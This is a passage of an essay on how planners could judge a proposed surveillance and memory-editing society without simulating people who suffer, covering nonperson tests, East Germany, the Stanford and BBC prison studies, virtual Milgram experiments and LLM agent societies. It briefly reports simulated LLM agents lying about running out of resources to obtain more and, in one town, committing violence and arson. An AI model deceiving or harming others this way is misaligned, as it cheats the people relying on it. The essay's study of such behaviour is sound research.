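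The planners need a test that can show a program is not a person, even when the program is good enough to predict how human beings will react to a life nobody has lived. This is difficult because such programs are the most likely to be people. It is easy to write a test that is never wrong because it always returns "don't know", or one that rules out pocket calculators, but neither is enough for the planners. Yudkowsky has no test that is. He thinks the designers would, in theory, only have to understand consciousness well enough to recognise when it is absent, but he suspects that in practice nobody can clear up just part of their confusion about it.

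Theories of consciousness suggest tests for whether simulated people are conscious. A biological naturalist could rule out consciousness in anything that isn't alive, including every program on an ordinary computer. A supporter of integrated information theory could examine the computer's wiring and rule it out for most of the same programs. A functionalist would accept neither test. So the planners would have to be nearly certain of a theory before they relied on its test for a million simulated people. If the theory were wrong, it would probably be wrong about all of them.

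A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asks whether personhood is all or nothing. He cares less about a dog than a human, and less about a fly than a dog, but more about a real fly than a clockwork one. A program could fall well short of being a person and still suffer as a dog does. The planners should therefore use a test that rules out moral patients, not only people. Such a test would be harder for a program to pass and probably harder to write.

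### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Bradley and Saad's "Access, Monitor, Prevent" strategy for preventing digital suffering would approve an advanced digital mind only if it is sufficiently like a person, because only then can anyone tell what it feels. This is the opposite of a nonperson test, which approves a program because it is sufficiently unlike a person.

People can have *access* to a digital mind's experiences only if that mind is at one end of a series like the one in the dancing qualia argument, with a healthy adult human at the other end. Its makers then *monitor* it for the signs that accompany suffering in humans, including reports, behaviour and the internal activity that neuroscientists have learned to recognise, and *prevent* it from entering any state that has those signs.

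The strategy favours emulations of human brains, like Emma, and forbids advanced systems whose minds are organised differently. This would exclude most systems that machine-learning researchers might build and most forms of superintelligence. Bradley and Saad know that this makes people less likely to accept the strategy, and they discuss ways to relax it.

Checking that a mind qualifies is also difficult. Nobody is allowed to build the series to test it, because that would create the minds before they were approved. The makers would have to rely on theory and on what they know about neurons and chips. Bradley and Saad suggest that simpler minds, with only the parts of a human mind that a task needs, might be easier to check.

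The strategy is also hard to apply to the surveillance society because the human at the end of the series must be free of psychiatric disorders and of technological changes to the mind. Someone who has edited her memories does not qualify, so the planners would lose access to the inhabitants' experiences as soon as the inhabitants began to use the technology being studied. Bradley and Saad consider admitting people with technological changes, but mainly changes that leave conscious experience much as it was, and losing the memory of a marriage may not be such a change.

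The other problem is that the planners want to find out whether people suffer, but under this strategy they would intervene whenever someone started to. If each simulated person had only a 0.01 per cent chance of a really bad day, about a hundred people in a population of a million would have one on the first day. The planners could prevent this suffering by shielding people from whatever upset them or by changing how their minds responded to it, but they would then be observing a different society.

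Bradley and Saad consider allowing some suffering. The most cautious version would permit it only in minds whose lives are worth living, and only if it benefits the sufferers and also does some wider good. This might allow ordinary grief, but it would rule out misery that helps only people outside the simulation. They warn that looser rules would be controversial and could gradually lead to terrible abuses.

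The planners could still use the monitoring as an alarm. They might stop the simulation as soon as its people suffered more than people in a pleasant town. That would show when the society began to go wrong, but not whether it would have recovered or whether misery would have kept rising for forty years.

### Asking a machine who counts as a person

The planners might leave all this to a superintelligent machine. They could ask it to predict what they would conclude about personhood after thinking about it for a thousand years, and then use the answer to build a nonperson test.

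The obvious way to predict what people will conclude is to model their thinking. The machine would have to follow them through centuries of argument about whether they are conscious and how they know. Few requests seem more likely to make it create people. To ask the question safely, the planners would first need to tell the machine which models it may not run, which requires already knowing the answer.

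One reader of Yudkowsky's post asks why the designers of a friendly machine have to solve this problem when the machine could solve it for them. The reply in the comments is that the machine would have to understand consciousness "without ever simulating anything conscious". Another commenter suggests that the designers could avoid defining a person by pointing to all the people who exist. That would specify whose wishes the machine should consult, but the designers would still need to be sure that it didn't create any people while working out the rest.

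Another commenter proposes that the machine reason about a forbidden model without running it, as a mathematician can prove things about a program without running it. This might work for some questions, but the machine's reasoning is also a computation, and the commenter accepts that it would have to pass the same test.

The planners have time to do the thousand years of thinking themselves, so they don't need to let the machine create people until it finds a safe method, as a project with less time might.

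## Substitutes drawn from history and from consenting participants

Since nobody can yet tell whether a detailed simulation contains people who suffer, the planners should first find out how much they can learn without one. Many people have already lived in bad societies, and reading about their lives creates no new victims. Researchers have also set up small, temporary bad societies and paid volunteers to live in them.

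### One country under two governments

In a natural experiment, events that no researcher arranged put similar people into different conditions, and researchers compare what happens to them. The division of Germany after the Second World War is one example. The Soviet Union occupied the east and the Western allies occupied the rest, and from 1949 to 1990 there were two German states. People on both sides spoke the same language and had lived through the same dictatorship and war. But East Germany had one ruling party, a planned economy and a secret police force, the Stasi, which persuaded people to inform on their neighbours, colleagues and sometimes their families. By 1989 the Stasi had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers in a country of about 16 million.

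The planners could compare East and West Germany to rule out any explanation that applies equally to both. If East Germans trusted strangers less than West Germans did, the reason must be something that differed between the two states, not the German language or the Nazi period, which both shared.

East Germans lived with surveillance, but also with shortages, censorship and a border that guards would shoot them for crossing. A simple comparison of East and West Germany measures the effect of all these things together. It also includes the effects of the Soviet Union dismantling East German factories while the United States sent aid to the West. Around three million people left East Germany before it closed the border in Berlin in 1961, and many of them were young and skilled, so some of the later differences between East and West may come from who stayed.

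Researchers could better isolate the effect of surveillance by comparing districts within East Germany, which shared a party and an economy but might have had very different numbers of informers. However, the Stasi may have recruited most heavily where it expected trouble, in which case distrust could be a cause of the spying as well as a result.

East Germans also could not watch the Stasi as it watched them, whereas in the planners' society everyone can watch everyone. If the harm comes from not knowing who is watching, or from being unable to watch them in return, the planners' version might do much less harm. A small village where everybody knows everybody's business may be a better guide to that society than a police state.

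The German case is useful partly because the state ended. While it lasted, anyone who answered a survey had a reason to lie. After 1990 people could speak freely and read their own Stasi files, and some discovered that a friend had been informing on them. Members of a society who had erased their memories might never get a similar chance to speak freely and learn what had happened.

History offers almost no evidence about memory editing itself. Governments have burned archives, retouched photographs and punished people for mentioning the dead, but the people who stayed silent still remembered. Injury and illness have destroyed some people's memories, but not by choice or across a whole population. More archival research would not fill this gap, because people could only leave records of ways of life they had the means to live. Much of a long reflection would probably concern proposals that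 depend on new technology, and planners would have to judge those by piecing together evidence about their separate parts. If Gaus is right that the parts of a society interact, the planners could still misjudge how the whole would work.

Even so, history could change whether simulations are worth running as a general policy. In the earlier example, the simulation's correct warnings prevented an average of 0.7 billion person-years of suffering. Suppose historians can already identify half of the bad proposals without rejecting any sound ones. The simulation's correct warnings would prevent only 0.35 billion person-years of suffering, while its false alarms would still add 0.36 billion. The planners would do slightly better without the simulation even if nobody suffered inside it. But when there is no historical evidence about a proposal, its original odds of being bad still apply. This is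 a reason to run far fewer simulations, but it doesn't rule out simulating the surveillance society.

### The Stanford prison

Where history has no suitable example, researchers can try to stage one. The best-known attempt is the Stanford Prison Experiment, which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues ran in a university basement in August 1971. In *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*, Haney, Banks and Zimbardo explain that they wanted to know whether prisons are brutal because of the people in them or because of the institution. They couldn't tell by observing real prisons, because the inmates and guards there might already be unusual people, so they built a mock prison and had ordinary people fill both roles.

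The researchers advertised in a newspaper for men to take part in a study of prison life for $15 a day. Seventy-five replied, and the researchers used questionnaires and interviews to choose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature. They assigned the roles of guard and prisoner at random. Not all 24 took part, and the analysis covers ten prisoners and eleven guards.

The local police arrested the prisoners at their homes, and the experimenters brought them blindfolded to the basement. They stripped each man, sprayed him with deodorant as if he had lice, and made him wear a numbered smock and an ankle chain. Prisoners stayed day and night, three to a small cell, while the guards worked eight-hour shifts and went home. The experimenters forbade physical violence.

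The researchers had planned to continue for up to two weeks but stopped after six days. By then they had released five prisoners. Four had similar symptoms of severe distress, which appeared as early as the second day, and the fifth had a rash that the researchers thought was psychosomatic. Roll calls took ten minutes at first, but some later lasted several hours. Guards made 61 of the 67 insults the researchers counted on their videotapes. When the study ended, the remaining prisoners were delighted and most of the guards seemed upset.

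Personality tests taken beforehand had found no significant differences between the two groups, so Haney and colleagues concluded that the prison itself had produced the behaviour. They described the guards' aggression as a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and having the power that went with it. If this were right, it would be the kind of negative result the planners want. They could reject an institution regardless of who would run it, because it would corrupt almost anyone.

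This conclusion holds only if the guards worked out for themselves how to behave. Haney and colleagues wrote that they had intentionally given the guards only minimal guidelines. But Le Texier searched the experiment's archives and interviewed 15 participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners. Nobody had told the guards that they were subjects too. The experiment also borrowed from one that students in Zimbardo's class had devised and run three months earlier.

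Some of the coaching was recorded. In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* points to an 18-minute recording of a meeting between a reluctant guard, John Mark, and David Jaffe, the student who played the prison's warden. Jaffe urges Mark to be tougher and tells him the study could help reform prisons. *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (Reicher and Haslam, 2006) quotes the briefing in which Zimbardo told the guards they could create boredom, some fear, and a sense that "their life is totally controlled by us".

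The prisoners' distress was real regardless of who thought of the rules. But the guards may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, so the experiment no longer shows that a uniform and some power are enough to make an ordinary man cruel. Reicher and Haslam point to a 1979 study in which Lovibond and colleagues trained guards to respect prisoners as individuals and include them in decisions. Both guards and prisoners then behaved much less aggressively. Even at Stanford, some guards were strict but fair, and a few hardly used their power at all.

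Planners who expect the surveillance society to fail could easily make the same mistake when they write the rules for its simulated officials.

They might also find it hard to withdraw a dramatic result. Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?*, a guest post written after Zimbardo's death in October 2024, notes that penologists and psychologists had always treated the study with scepticism. The study became famous anyway. Even *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, which asks how such a study became so influential, says that half the prisoners had nervous breakdowns, although the original report counts the man with the rash in that half. A civilisation might likewise avoid a good way of life for centuries because of one memorable simulated failure that nobody has checked.

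### The BBC Prison Study

For thirty years almost nobody checked the Stanford result. Reicher and Haslam argue that this was partly because the harm in that experiment made similar ones ethically unacceptable, so psychologists who doubted Zimbardo's explanation could not produce comparable evidence against it. In December 2001 Reicher and Haslam ran their own study, which the BBC filmed for television. They wanted to see whether people given unequal roles would simply accept them, and did not try to copy the Stanford experiment exactly.

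The researchers chose 15 men from 332 applicants after psychological tests, a weekend of assessment by clinical psychologists, and medical and police checks. They matched the men on racism, authoritarianism and the desire for social dominance before assigning five to be guards and ten to be prisoners, one of whom joined later. Two clinical psychologists watched throughout and could remove anyone, and an independent ethics committee could end the study at any time.

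The guards had better food and beds, keys to every door, an isolation cell and a surveillance system for looking into the prisoners' cells. The experimenters told them to keep the institution running smoothly but gave them no guidance on how. The guards wrote most of the rules themselves.

At first the prisoners believed that a well-behaved prisoner could become a guard, and several tried to earn the promotion. On the third day the guards promoted one man, and the experimenters announced that there would be no more promotions. The other prisoners then began to work together against the guards. The guards had never agreed on how strict to be, and several disliked having authority. When a prisoner threw his plate to the ground and demanded better food, some guards wanted to punish him and others wanted to give way. On the evening of the sixth day, prisoners broke out of a cell and occupied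 the guards' quarters, and everyone accepted that the regime was over.

Most of the men chose to carry on as a self-governing commune. It worked very well at first, but it had no way of dealing with members who broke its rules, and within a day some of them were plotting to destroy it. By the eighth day, four men were proposing a much harsher prison with themselves as the guards. Supporters of the commune listened in near silence, and some later admitted that they had become less opposed to a strong social order in which someone else took responsibility. Measured authoritarian attitudes had risen across the group. The researchers ended the study that day, two days short of its planned maximum length, because the commune no longer worked and their ethical rules forbade the force the new regime would have needed.

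Reicher and Haslam think tyranny becomes attractive when groups fail and their members feel powerless. They concluded that belonging to a powerful group is not enough to make people tyrannical. Zimbardo (2006), in *On rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, rejected the study and questioned whether research that served the interests of television could be scientifically legitimate. One can reasonably worry that men who expect to appear on national television will avoid looking like tyrants. Reicher and Haslam accept that the cameras had some effect but reply that the filming never changed, so it can't explain why the prisoners became rebellious only after the promotion or why the group later drifted towards tyranny.

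The men said they were acutely aware of the cameras at first and then increasingly forgot them, except in quiet moments, such as when a camera moved in a cell late at night. The guards were afraid of being authoritarian and of appearing so. Universal surveillance might restrain powerful people in the same way. But these men expected to go home within days to an audience that disapproved of tyrants, and the officials of a permanent surveillance society might have no such audience.

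The BBC study was run only once, with 15 men. Reicher and Haslam say that different participants might have produced a quite different outcome, and that a poor breakfast on the last morning helped to demoralise the commune, whose members wrongly took it as a sign of the experimenters' disapproval. One run can't show how often prisons fail in this way, but it is enough to refute the claim that people naturally accept the roles an institution gives them.

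The Stanford study hurt people more than Reicher and Haslam's did, and it produced weaker evidence. The Stanford researchers recorded only about 12 hours of video, admitted that they had tended to film the more dramatic events, and said that they had become too involved to be objective. Reicher and Haslam recorded everything and measured the men's attitudes and moods every day. Coaching and patchy records spoiled the Stanford result, and would have done so even if nobody had suffered. The suffering did nothing to make up for these flaws, and it discouraged other researchers from finding out whether the result was true. Planners who stopped after one simulation because it had gone horribly would also be left not knowing whether its result was true.

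A supporter of detailed simulations could point out that the BBC study stopped just as the new tyranny was about to begin. The safeguards that protected the men from harm also prevented the researchers from seeing what life under that regime would have been like. Any experiment with volunteers has this limit if the people running it are decent.

### A victim who was not there

Researchers can sometimes go further by using a pretend victim. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people to give a stranger electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the stranger was an actor, but the participants did not know this. In one version, 26 of the 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite his screams. Many were very distressed, and the ethical controversy made the experiment almost impossible to repeat.

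*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) repeated Milgram's experiment with a virtual woman as the Learner. The 34 participants, recruited at University College London, all knew that she was not real and could not feel the shocks. Twenty-three saw her life-sized behind a screen, and she protested and demanded to stop as the shocks grew stronger. The other 11 saw her only during a brief introduction and then received her answers as text, without protests. The experiment called for 20 shocks.

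| Measure | Learner visible (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Stopped early or thought of stopping | 12 | 1 |
| Mean heart rate before the test (beats per minute) | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Mean heart rate near the end | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Median wait before treating her silence on question 28 as a mistake | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

The researchers also measured participants' skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. It was higher in the group that could see the Learner, and the difference was clearest for the later shocks. The most informative measure is perhaps how long participants waited. By question 28 the Learner had stopped answering and only stared, and the instructions said to treat silence as a wrong answer. People who could see her often waited, and eight of them repeated the question. Two participants later admitted that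 they had tried to help her by stressing the correct answer when reading out the choices.

Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) looked for this kind of help in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, a study with 40 participants and 20 controls. They found that people who went through the virtual Milgram scenario put more emphasis on the correct word. Counting only the shocks would have missed this, because people can obey an order while quietly trying to protect the person it harms.

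Some of the evidence is less clear than it looks in the table. The Learner protested only when she was visible, so it is unclear whether participants were reacting to her face, her voice or her objections. Five of the 12 who wanted to stop knew Milgram's work well, although Slater and colleagues found no sign that this explained the difference between the groups. Participants also reacted more mildly than Milgram's did, as one would expect from people who knew that nobody was in pain.

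The Learner's crudeness is the most useful detail for the planners. Slater and colleagues say that nobody could have confused her with a real person, yet she still made people's hearts beat faster. To study how people treat a victim, researchers need only a figure that looks and sounds enough like one, without a humanlike mind. But they can't use such a figure to study what victims go through. The Learner cried out because someone had programmed the computer to play a cry, so repeating the experiment would reveal nothing about how an electric shock feels or what it does to someone later.

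Experiments with virtual victims can still put participants at risk. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review from December 2025, welcomes virtual experiments as a way to study situations that nobody could ethically create in real life, but cites a critic who thought the virtual Milgram study was "capable of traumatizing its subject". Slater and colleagues add that if virtual reality became indistinguishable from reality, the ethical problem would return, since participants might believe they were really hurting someone.

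Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, worked with a director and 14 professional actors. The actors developed characters and then went through versions of Milgram's experiment in role, without knowing what would happen. This method protects participants, but the results may partly reflect how actors think such characters would behave.

*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) uses real but only mildly painful shocks, which volunteers in pairs take turns giving and receiving. The method therefore has a real recipient, who has consented and can describe the experience. But no ethics committee would allow severe pain, so the method offers little help with the kind of suffering that would make a whole society a failure.

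Researchers have also put participants in the victim's place. *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* (2020) reports that people who had experienced virtual harassment from the victim's point of view went along less with pressure to hurt someone in a later Milgram scenario. A planner could spend an hour in a virtual version of the surveillance society and learn something about how it feels to be watched by strangers, although she would know that she could take the headset off.

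### What the planners could find out

With these methods, the planners could answer a fair number of their questions about the surveillance society. A town of volunteers could live for a year with cameras whose footage anyone can watch. This would show whether people commit fewer crimes, use what they see to bully each other, and stop noticing the cameras, as the men in the BBC study did. East German records would help the planners study the longer-term effects on trust.

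The planners could also study how people treat someone who has lost a memory. In virtual reality, a participant might watch a neighbour being humiliated and then meet her the next day, when she doesn't remember it. Some participants might tell her what happened, and some might laugh at her or avoid her. No real neighbour would have to suffer, and the planners could vary the scene hundreds of times.

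Learning how the neighbour feels would require a real person. Doctors already use sedatives that leave patients with little memory of an operation. A volunteer could take one, do something mildly embarrassing in front of friends, and report the next day how it feels that they remember it and she does not. This would directly test one possible cause of misery. But the drug stops a new memory from forming, and never storing the memory of an awkward evening may be very different from erasing twenty years of marriage.

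Trials with volunteers also have to let people leave, and those who leave are not a random sample. In the Stanford prison experiment, the prisoners who stayed to the end scored on average more than twice as high on a test of authoritarian attitudes as those the researchers released early. The groups were tiny and the difference was not statistically significant, but a town of volunteers could similarly lose its unhappiest people.

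The hardest questions are about long-term effects. The Stanford prison experiment lasted six days and the BBC prison study eight, while East Germany lasted forty years, long enough for people to grow up there and have children. History can therefore show how a society affects a second generation, but only for arrangements that someone has already tried. Volunteers can try a new arrangement, but they remember another life, and they can't consent on behalf of grandchildren who would have known only the new one. Without simulating anyone, the planners could learn how surveillance and forgetting affect adults who chose them, for a few years and at a level of distress that an ethics committee would accept. They would not learn whether people born into the society would become more miserable over several decades while still reporting that they were content.

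## Substitutes that use simulated agents unlikely to suffer

Unlike volunteers and archives, a simulation might show what happens to people born into a society that nobody has built. It doesn't have to contain anything like a person. The planners could start with agents so simple that no one seriously worries about their welfare, and add detail only when the simple agents stopped being useful.

### Agents that follow a rule

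Schelling's model of segregation, in which people with a slight preference for their own kind end up living apart, is small enough to work through by hand. Six people of type X and six of type O start on a grid of sixteen squares, alternating like the colours of a chessboard, with four squares empty. A person's neighbours are those on adjacent squares, including diagonal ones. She is content if at least half are of her type. People take turns row by row from the top left, and anyone who isn't content moves to the nearest empty square where she would be, counting steps up, down and sideways.

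| Row | Before | After five moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | X O X · | · O X X |
| 2 | O X O X | O O · X |
| 3 | · O X O | O O X · |
| 4 | O X · · | O · X X |

The X in the top left corner has only one X among its three neighbours, so it moves to the top right, where two of the three neighbours are X's. The X diagonally below the top left corner now has only two X's among its six neighbours, so it moves to the bottom row. An O takes the square it left, another O crosses the grid from right to left, and the last X on the left moves to the bottom right corner. All the agents are now content, and the two types occupy separate halves of the grid.

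At the start, 44 per cent of the average person's neighbours were her own type. By the end, 81 per cent were, and six of the twelve people had no neighbours of the other type, even though each person would have been content with half of her neighbours being her own type. If each had wanted only a third, nobody on the starting grid would have moved.

The planners could look for similar traps in the surveillance society. Suppose people start watching their neighbours once half of those neighbours are watching them. A few suspicious people might be enough to make a whole district watchful, even if most residents would rather leave each other alone. The planners could run this model a million times with different numbers without harming anyone.

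But the planners would have chosen the rule themselves, and running the model doesn't test whether real people follow it. It also doesn't measure how bad the result is. Segregation is bad because of what it does to people's schooling, safety and opinion of each other, none of which the model represents. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) lists Schelling's model among the classic rule-based models, and notes that such models struggle to capture how emotions, ethics and social structure change together. For a society where people can edit their memories, the planners mostly need to know about those changes.

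### Agents that write like people

Researchers can get richer behaviour by letting a large language model choose what each agent does. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a given text. Researchers give the model a description of a person and her situation, and use its output as her next action. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used this method in *Can We Fix Social Media?* to build a small social network and see whether it would go wrong.

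They based 500 users on a survey of American voters, with a realistic mixture of ages, incomes, religions and parties, and used the model to generate jobs and hobbies for them. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost someone else's post, or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from accounts they didn't follow.

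Three familiar problems appeared. Users mostly followed members of their own party, and the index Larooij and Törnberg report implies that about 92 per cent of follows stayed within a party. The most popular tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users also tended to attract more followers, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.11, and almost vanished in one of the five runs.

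Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies that other researchers had proposed, in stronger forms than a company would be likely to adopt:

- Showing strangers' posts in order of time instead of popularity cut the largest following from about 203 people to 56, but it strengthened the link between extreme views and influence.
- Giving less weight to popular posts also made attention more equal, though by less, and did nothing about the partisan divide.
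- Favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning weakened the link with extreme views and raised the share of follows between parties from about 8 to 13 per cent, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Showing people more posts from the other party had little effect, because they went on engaging with their own side.
- Hiding follower counts changed the network very little, and so did hiding biographies.

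This is close to what the planners want from a simulation. It suggests that an institution can go wrong without anyone intending it, and that the obvious fixes either fail or make something else worse. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their results support this better for the partisan divide than for the inequality, because the basic version of their network already favoured popular posts, and inequality fell sharply when they removed that preference.

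Researchers can check a simulated social network against experiments on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) used 13,835 simulated users to test ways of getting Twitter users to pay more attention to news. Adding two news posts to a feed of forty raised the share of the agents' activity that involved news from 1.1 to 7.6 per cent, and putting those two posts at the top raised it to 40.8 per cent. An earlier experiment that added news to human users' feeds found effects in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added.

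That is encouraging, but Li and colleagues checked only the effect of adding news, not the much larger effect of moving it to the top. They recommend using such agents to decide what to test on people, not to replace those tests. The planners could test their results on people only by building the surveillance society.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) came closer to simulating a whole society. Ten agents lived for fifteen days in a virtual town with a town hall, a library and a police station. They needed energy to stay alive and could vote on new laws. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception. The researchers ran five of these towns with the same rules, roles and starting resources, and changed only the language model behind the agents.

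| Language model | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 98 per cent of votes were in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes kept rising to the end |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; everyone was dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but no votes and no coordination |

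Someone who had seen only the Grok town might conclude that its constitution leads to violence, while someone who had seen only the Claude town might recommend the same constitution to everybody. If the planners tested the surveillance society with only one language model, they could easily mistake an effect of the model for an effect of surveillance.

The peaceful town's agents also told the most confirmed lies of any town, which a count of crimes would miss. In nearly all of the 18 cases, an agent claimed to have run out of resources and asked others for some, while the town's records showed that it still had plenty. These figures come from one run of each town, although Akkil and colleagues report that other runs went broadly the same way.

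### Agents that know the story

*Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* became much less convincing once people learned how Zimbardo had briefed the guards. Simulations with language models often have the same fault. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 such simulations. The auditors used six recent language models to look for instructions that pushed the agents towards the expected result, and the models flagged about half of the cases. In a simulation of how fake news spreads, for instance, researchers had told the agents to show confirmation bias because humans do. When the auditors removed that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent.

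Neutral instructions don't solve the problem, because a language model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment. Given only the instructions, the six models correctly identified what the researchers were studying in 65 per cent of cases. The figure was 51 per cent in a smaller pilot with older models, so more capable models may be less suitable as subjects. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which language models playing Milgram's participants obeyed much as people had. The models may imitate obedience well, or they may simply have reproduced a result from their training data, since psychology textbooks commonly describe Milgram's experiment.

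A model couldn't repeat the results of a textbook experiment on the surveillance society, because there aren't any. But it was probably trained on *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and thousands of other stories in which constant surveillance leads to fear and betrayal. If the simulated people became fearful and betrayed each other, the planners would have to ask whether they had discovered something about surveillance or whether the model had reproduced Orwell's plot. The auditors suggest using models trained only on texts older than the experiment in question. That might work for Milgram, but it would be harder to find training data with no stories about tyrants and spies.

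Agents can also be too nice. One of the audited simulations tested an old theory that people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies of each other. Agents who were given everyone's relationships as labels behaved as the theory predicts 61 per cent of the time. When they had to work out the relationships from conversation, this fell to 34 per cent, and they typically remarked on the quarrel and stayed friends with both sides. Agents this friendly might live happily under total surveillance, because none of them would use what they saw to humiliate others.

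So language-model agents could make the planners reject a good society because it resembles a famous dystopia, or accept a bad one because its simulated inhabitants are unusually kind. One word in an agent's personality description can also fundamentally change how it acts, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) points out that results can also depend on when each agent acts and what it can see, which researchers often treat as technical details.

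*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review by Larooij and Törnberg, found that many researchers judge their simulations only by whether the behaviour looks believable. That is a poor standard for a simulated dystopia, because fictional dystopias can be believable too. A better standard is whether the result holds when researchers change the model, the wording and the order of events. Larooij and Törnberg did some of this testing on their own simulated social network, and got the same broad pattern with two other language models. The planners could require much more of this testing, because repeating such a simulation is cheap and probably harms no one.

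### Whether language-model agents have welfare

Using these agents is only probably harmless, because nobody knows for certain that they have no welfare. Scientists broadly agree that current AI systems aren't conscious. Saad thinks it is unclear whether any existing computer technology is the right kind to produce consciousness, and whether systems built by machine learning could be conscious at all.

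The agents' behaviour is weak evidence of whether they suffer. In the town with a mixture of models, an agent named Lovely built a brick monument to the agents who had died. A person who did this would probably be grieving, but a program trained on human writing would probably produce signs of mourning whether or not it felt anything. It could just as easily produce a calm denial that it felt anything.

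It is also unclear who would be suffering. In Larooij and Törnberg's network, a single language model generated all 500 users' actions, one request at a time. Li and colleagues' agents remembered only their five most recent turns. Between requests, such an agent is little more than stored text. If the model did have experiences while writing a terrified citizen's words, they might not be experiences of terror, just as an actor playing a grieving widow doesn't have to grieve.

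This uncertainty is easier to accept than the uncertainty about detailed brain simulations, because language-model agents differ from humans in so many ways. But some of those differences are faults that researchers are trying to correct. *The PIMMUR Principles* recommends giving agents varied backgrounds and lasting memories that change how they see things, and keeping them from realising that they are in an experiment. These are sensible ways to get better evidence. But if the planners keep making such improvements for long enough, they could end up with the simulated people they were trying to avoid, without being able to tell from any single improvement that this had happened.

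### Agents that cannot feel bad

The planners could instead try to simulate people in detail but leave out the suffering. Saad suggests something like this for medical research, where scientists could replace animals in painful experiments with simulated counterparts that are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences.

A philosophical zombie, who behaves exactly like a conscious person but isn't conscious, would be ideal for the planners, if zombies are possible and the planners could recognise one. In *Reality+*, Chalmers reports that when he polls people about a runaway trolley, most say they would kill five zombies to save one conscious human. Opinions are more divided on whether to kill one conscious chicken or a whole planet of zombies, and his own wavers. A simulated society is more like the planet than the five on the track, so some people would still object to mistreating its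 inhabitants even if everyone agreed that they felt nothing.

Another proposal is to simulate conscious people who have only pleasant experiences. For example, an inhabitant of the surveillance society would always feel at least mildly content. When a stranger looked through the record of her day, she would feel a little less good than before, but never bad. The planners would need to know whether she would behave as an ordinary person does.

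Simulated people who feel content might still rebel or leave. People often rebel because they think a government is unjust, and someone can think so while feeling well. People also leave places where they are fairly happy for places where they expect to be happier. If enough of the contented simulated people wanted to abolish surveillance or move away, the planners would learn something.

Other behaviour depends more directly on feeling bad. Fear makes people run before they think, and dread keeps them awake. People in despair stop trying, even when trying would help. Someone who has never felt worse than content can't despair, so a society that fails because its people give up would seem to work in a simulation of such people. The simulation would also hide the misery that critics of memory editing expect. Its people would be content and say so, and the planners would wrongly approve the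 society.

The designers could respond by giving small losses of pleasure all the effects of dread. Whenever this woman felt slightly less content, she would lie awake, avoid her neighbours and stop leaving the house. She would then behave realistically, but it would be harder to believe that she felt fine. The dancing qualia argument implies that if her mind works like a frightened person's, she probably feels much as that person does. The designers could make her mind different enough to be confident that she doesn't suffer, but then they would have less reason to expect her to act like a human being.

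Chalmers mentions reports of people who feel no pain, fear or anxiety but still have positive feelings. The planners could study such people to see which kinds of behaviour remain without these feelings. But they live among others who feel fear and can warn them about dangers and show them how people usually react, so a city in which no one had ever been afraid might be very different.

### Chalmers's Vulcans

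Chalmers also imagines a conscious being with no good or bad feelings. He calls it a Vulcan, after the unemotional Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, although Vulcans in the series do have some feelings. A philosophical Vulcan sees, hears and thinks about complicated things, but it never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or sadness. A person can look at a building or think about a meeting without feeling good or bad about it, and all of a Vulcan's experiences are like that.

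Vulcans still have goals. A Vulcan might want to advance science, help the people around it, make money or raise a family, and Chalmers's ordinary Vulcan also wants to go on living. A simulation of a million Vulcans could therefore show the planners which of the inhabitants' goals the society frustrated. A Vulcan scientist would object to surveillance if rivals used it to steal her ideas. She might erase a memory that distracted her from her work, and later find that she had lost something she needed. But the planners would learn nothing about grief or loneliness, and would have to guess how much harm those would add.

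On one view, this simulation would have no victims, because a Vulcan can neither suffer nor enjoy things. Jeremy Bentham held that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, and Peter Singer holds that only beings who can suffer or enjoy things have interests that count.

Chalmers rejects this view. He says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to get to work an hour sooner, even though the Vulcan has no happiness to lose. He also thinks it would be wrong to kill a whole planet of Vulcans to save one ordinary human. The Vulcans' desire to live could explain these judgments, so Chalmers imagines a Vulcan that doesn't care whether it lives or dies. He thinks killing it would still be monstrous. In his view, a being has moral status because it is conscious, and its feelings affect only how good or bad its life is.

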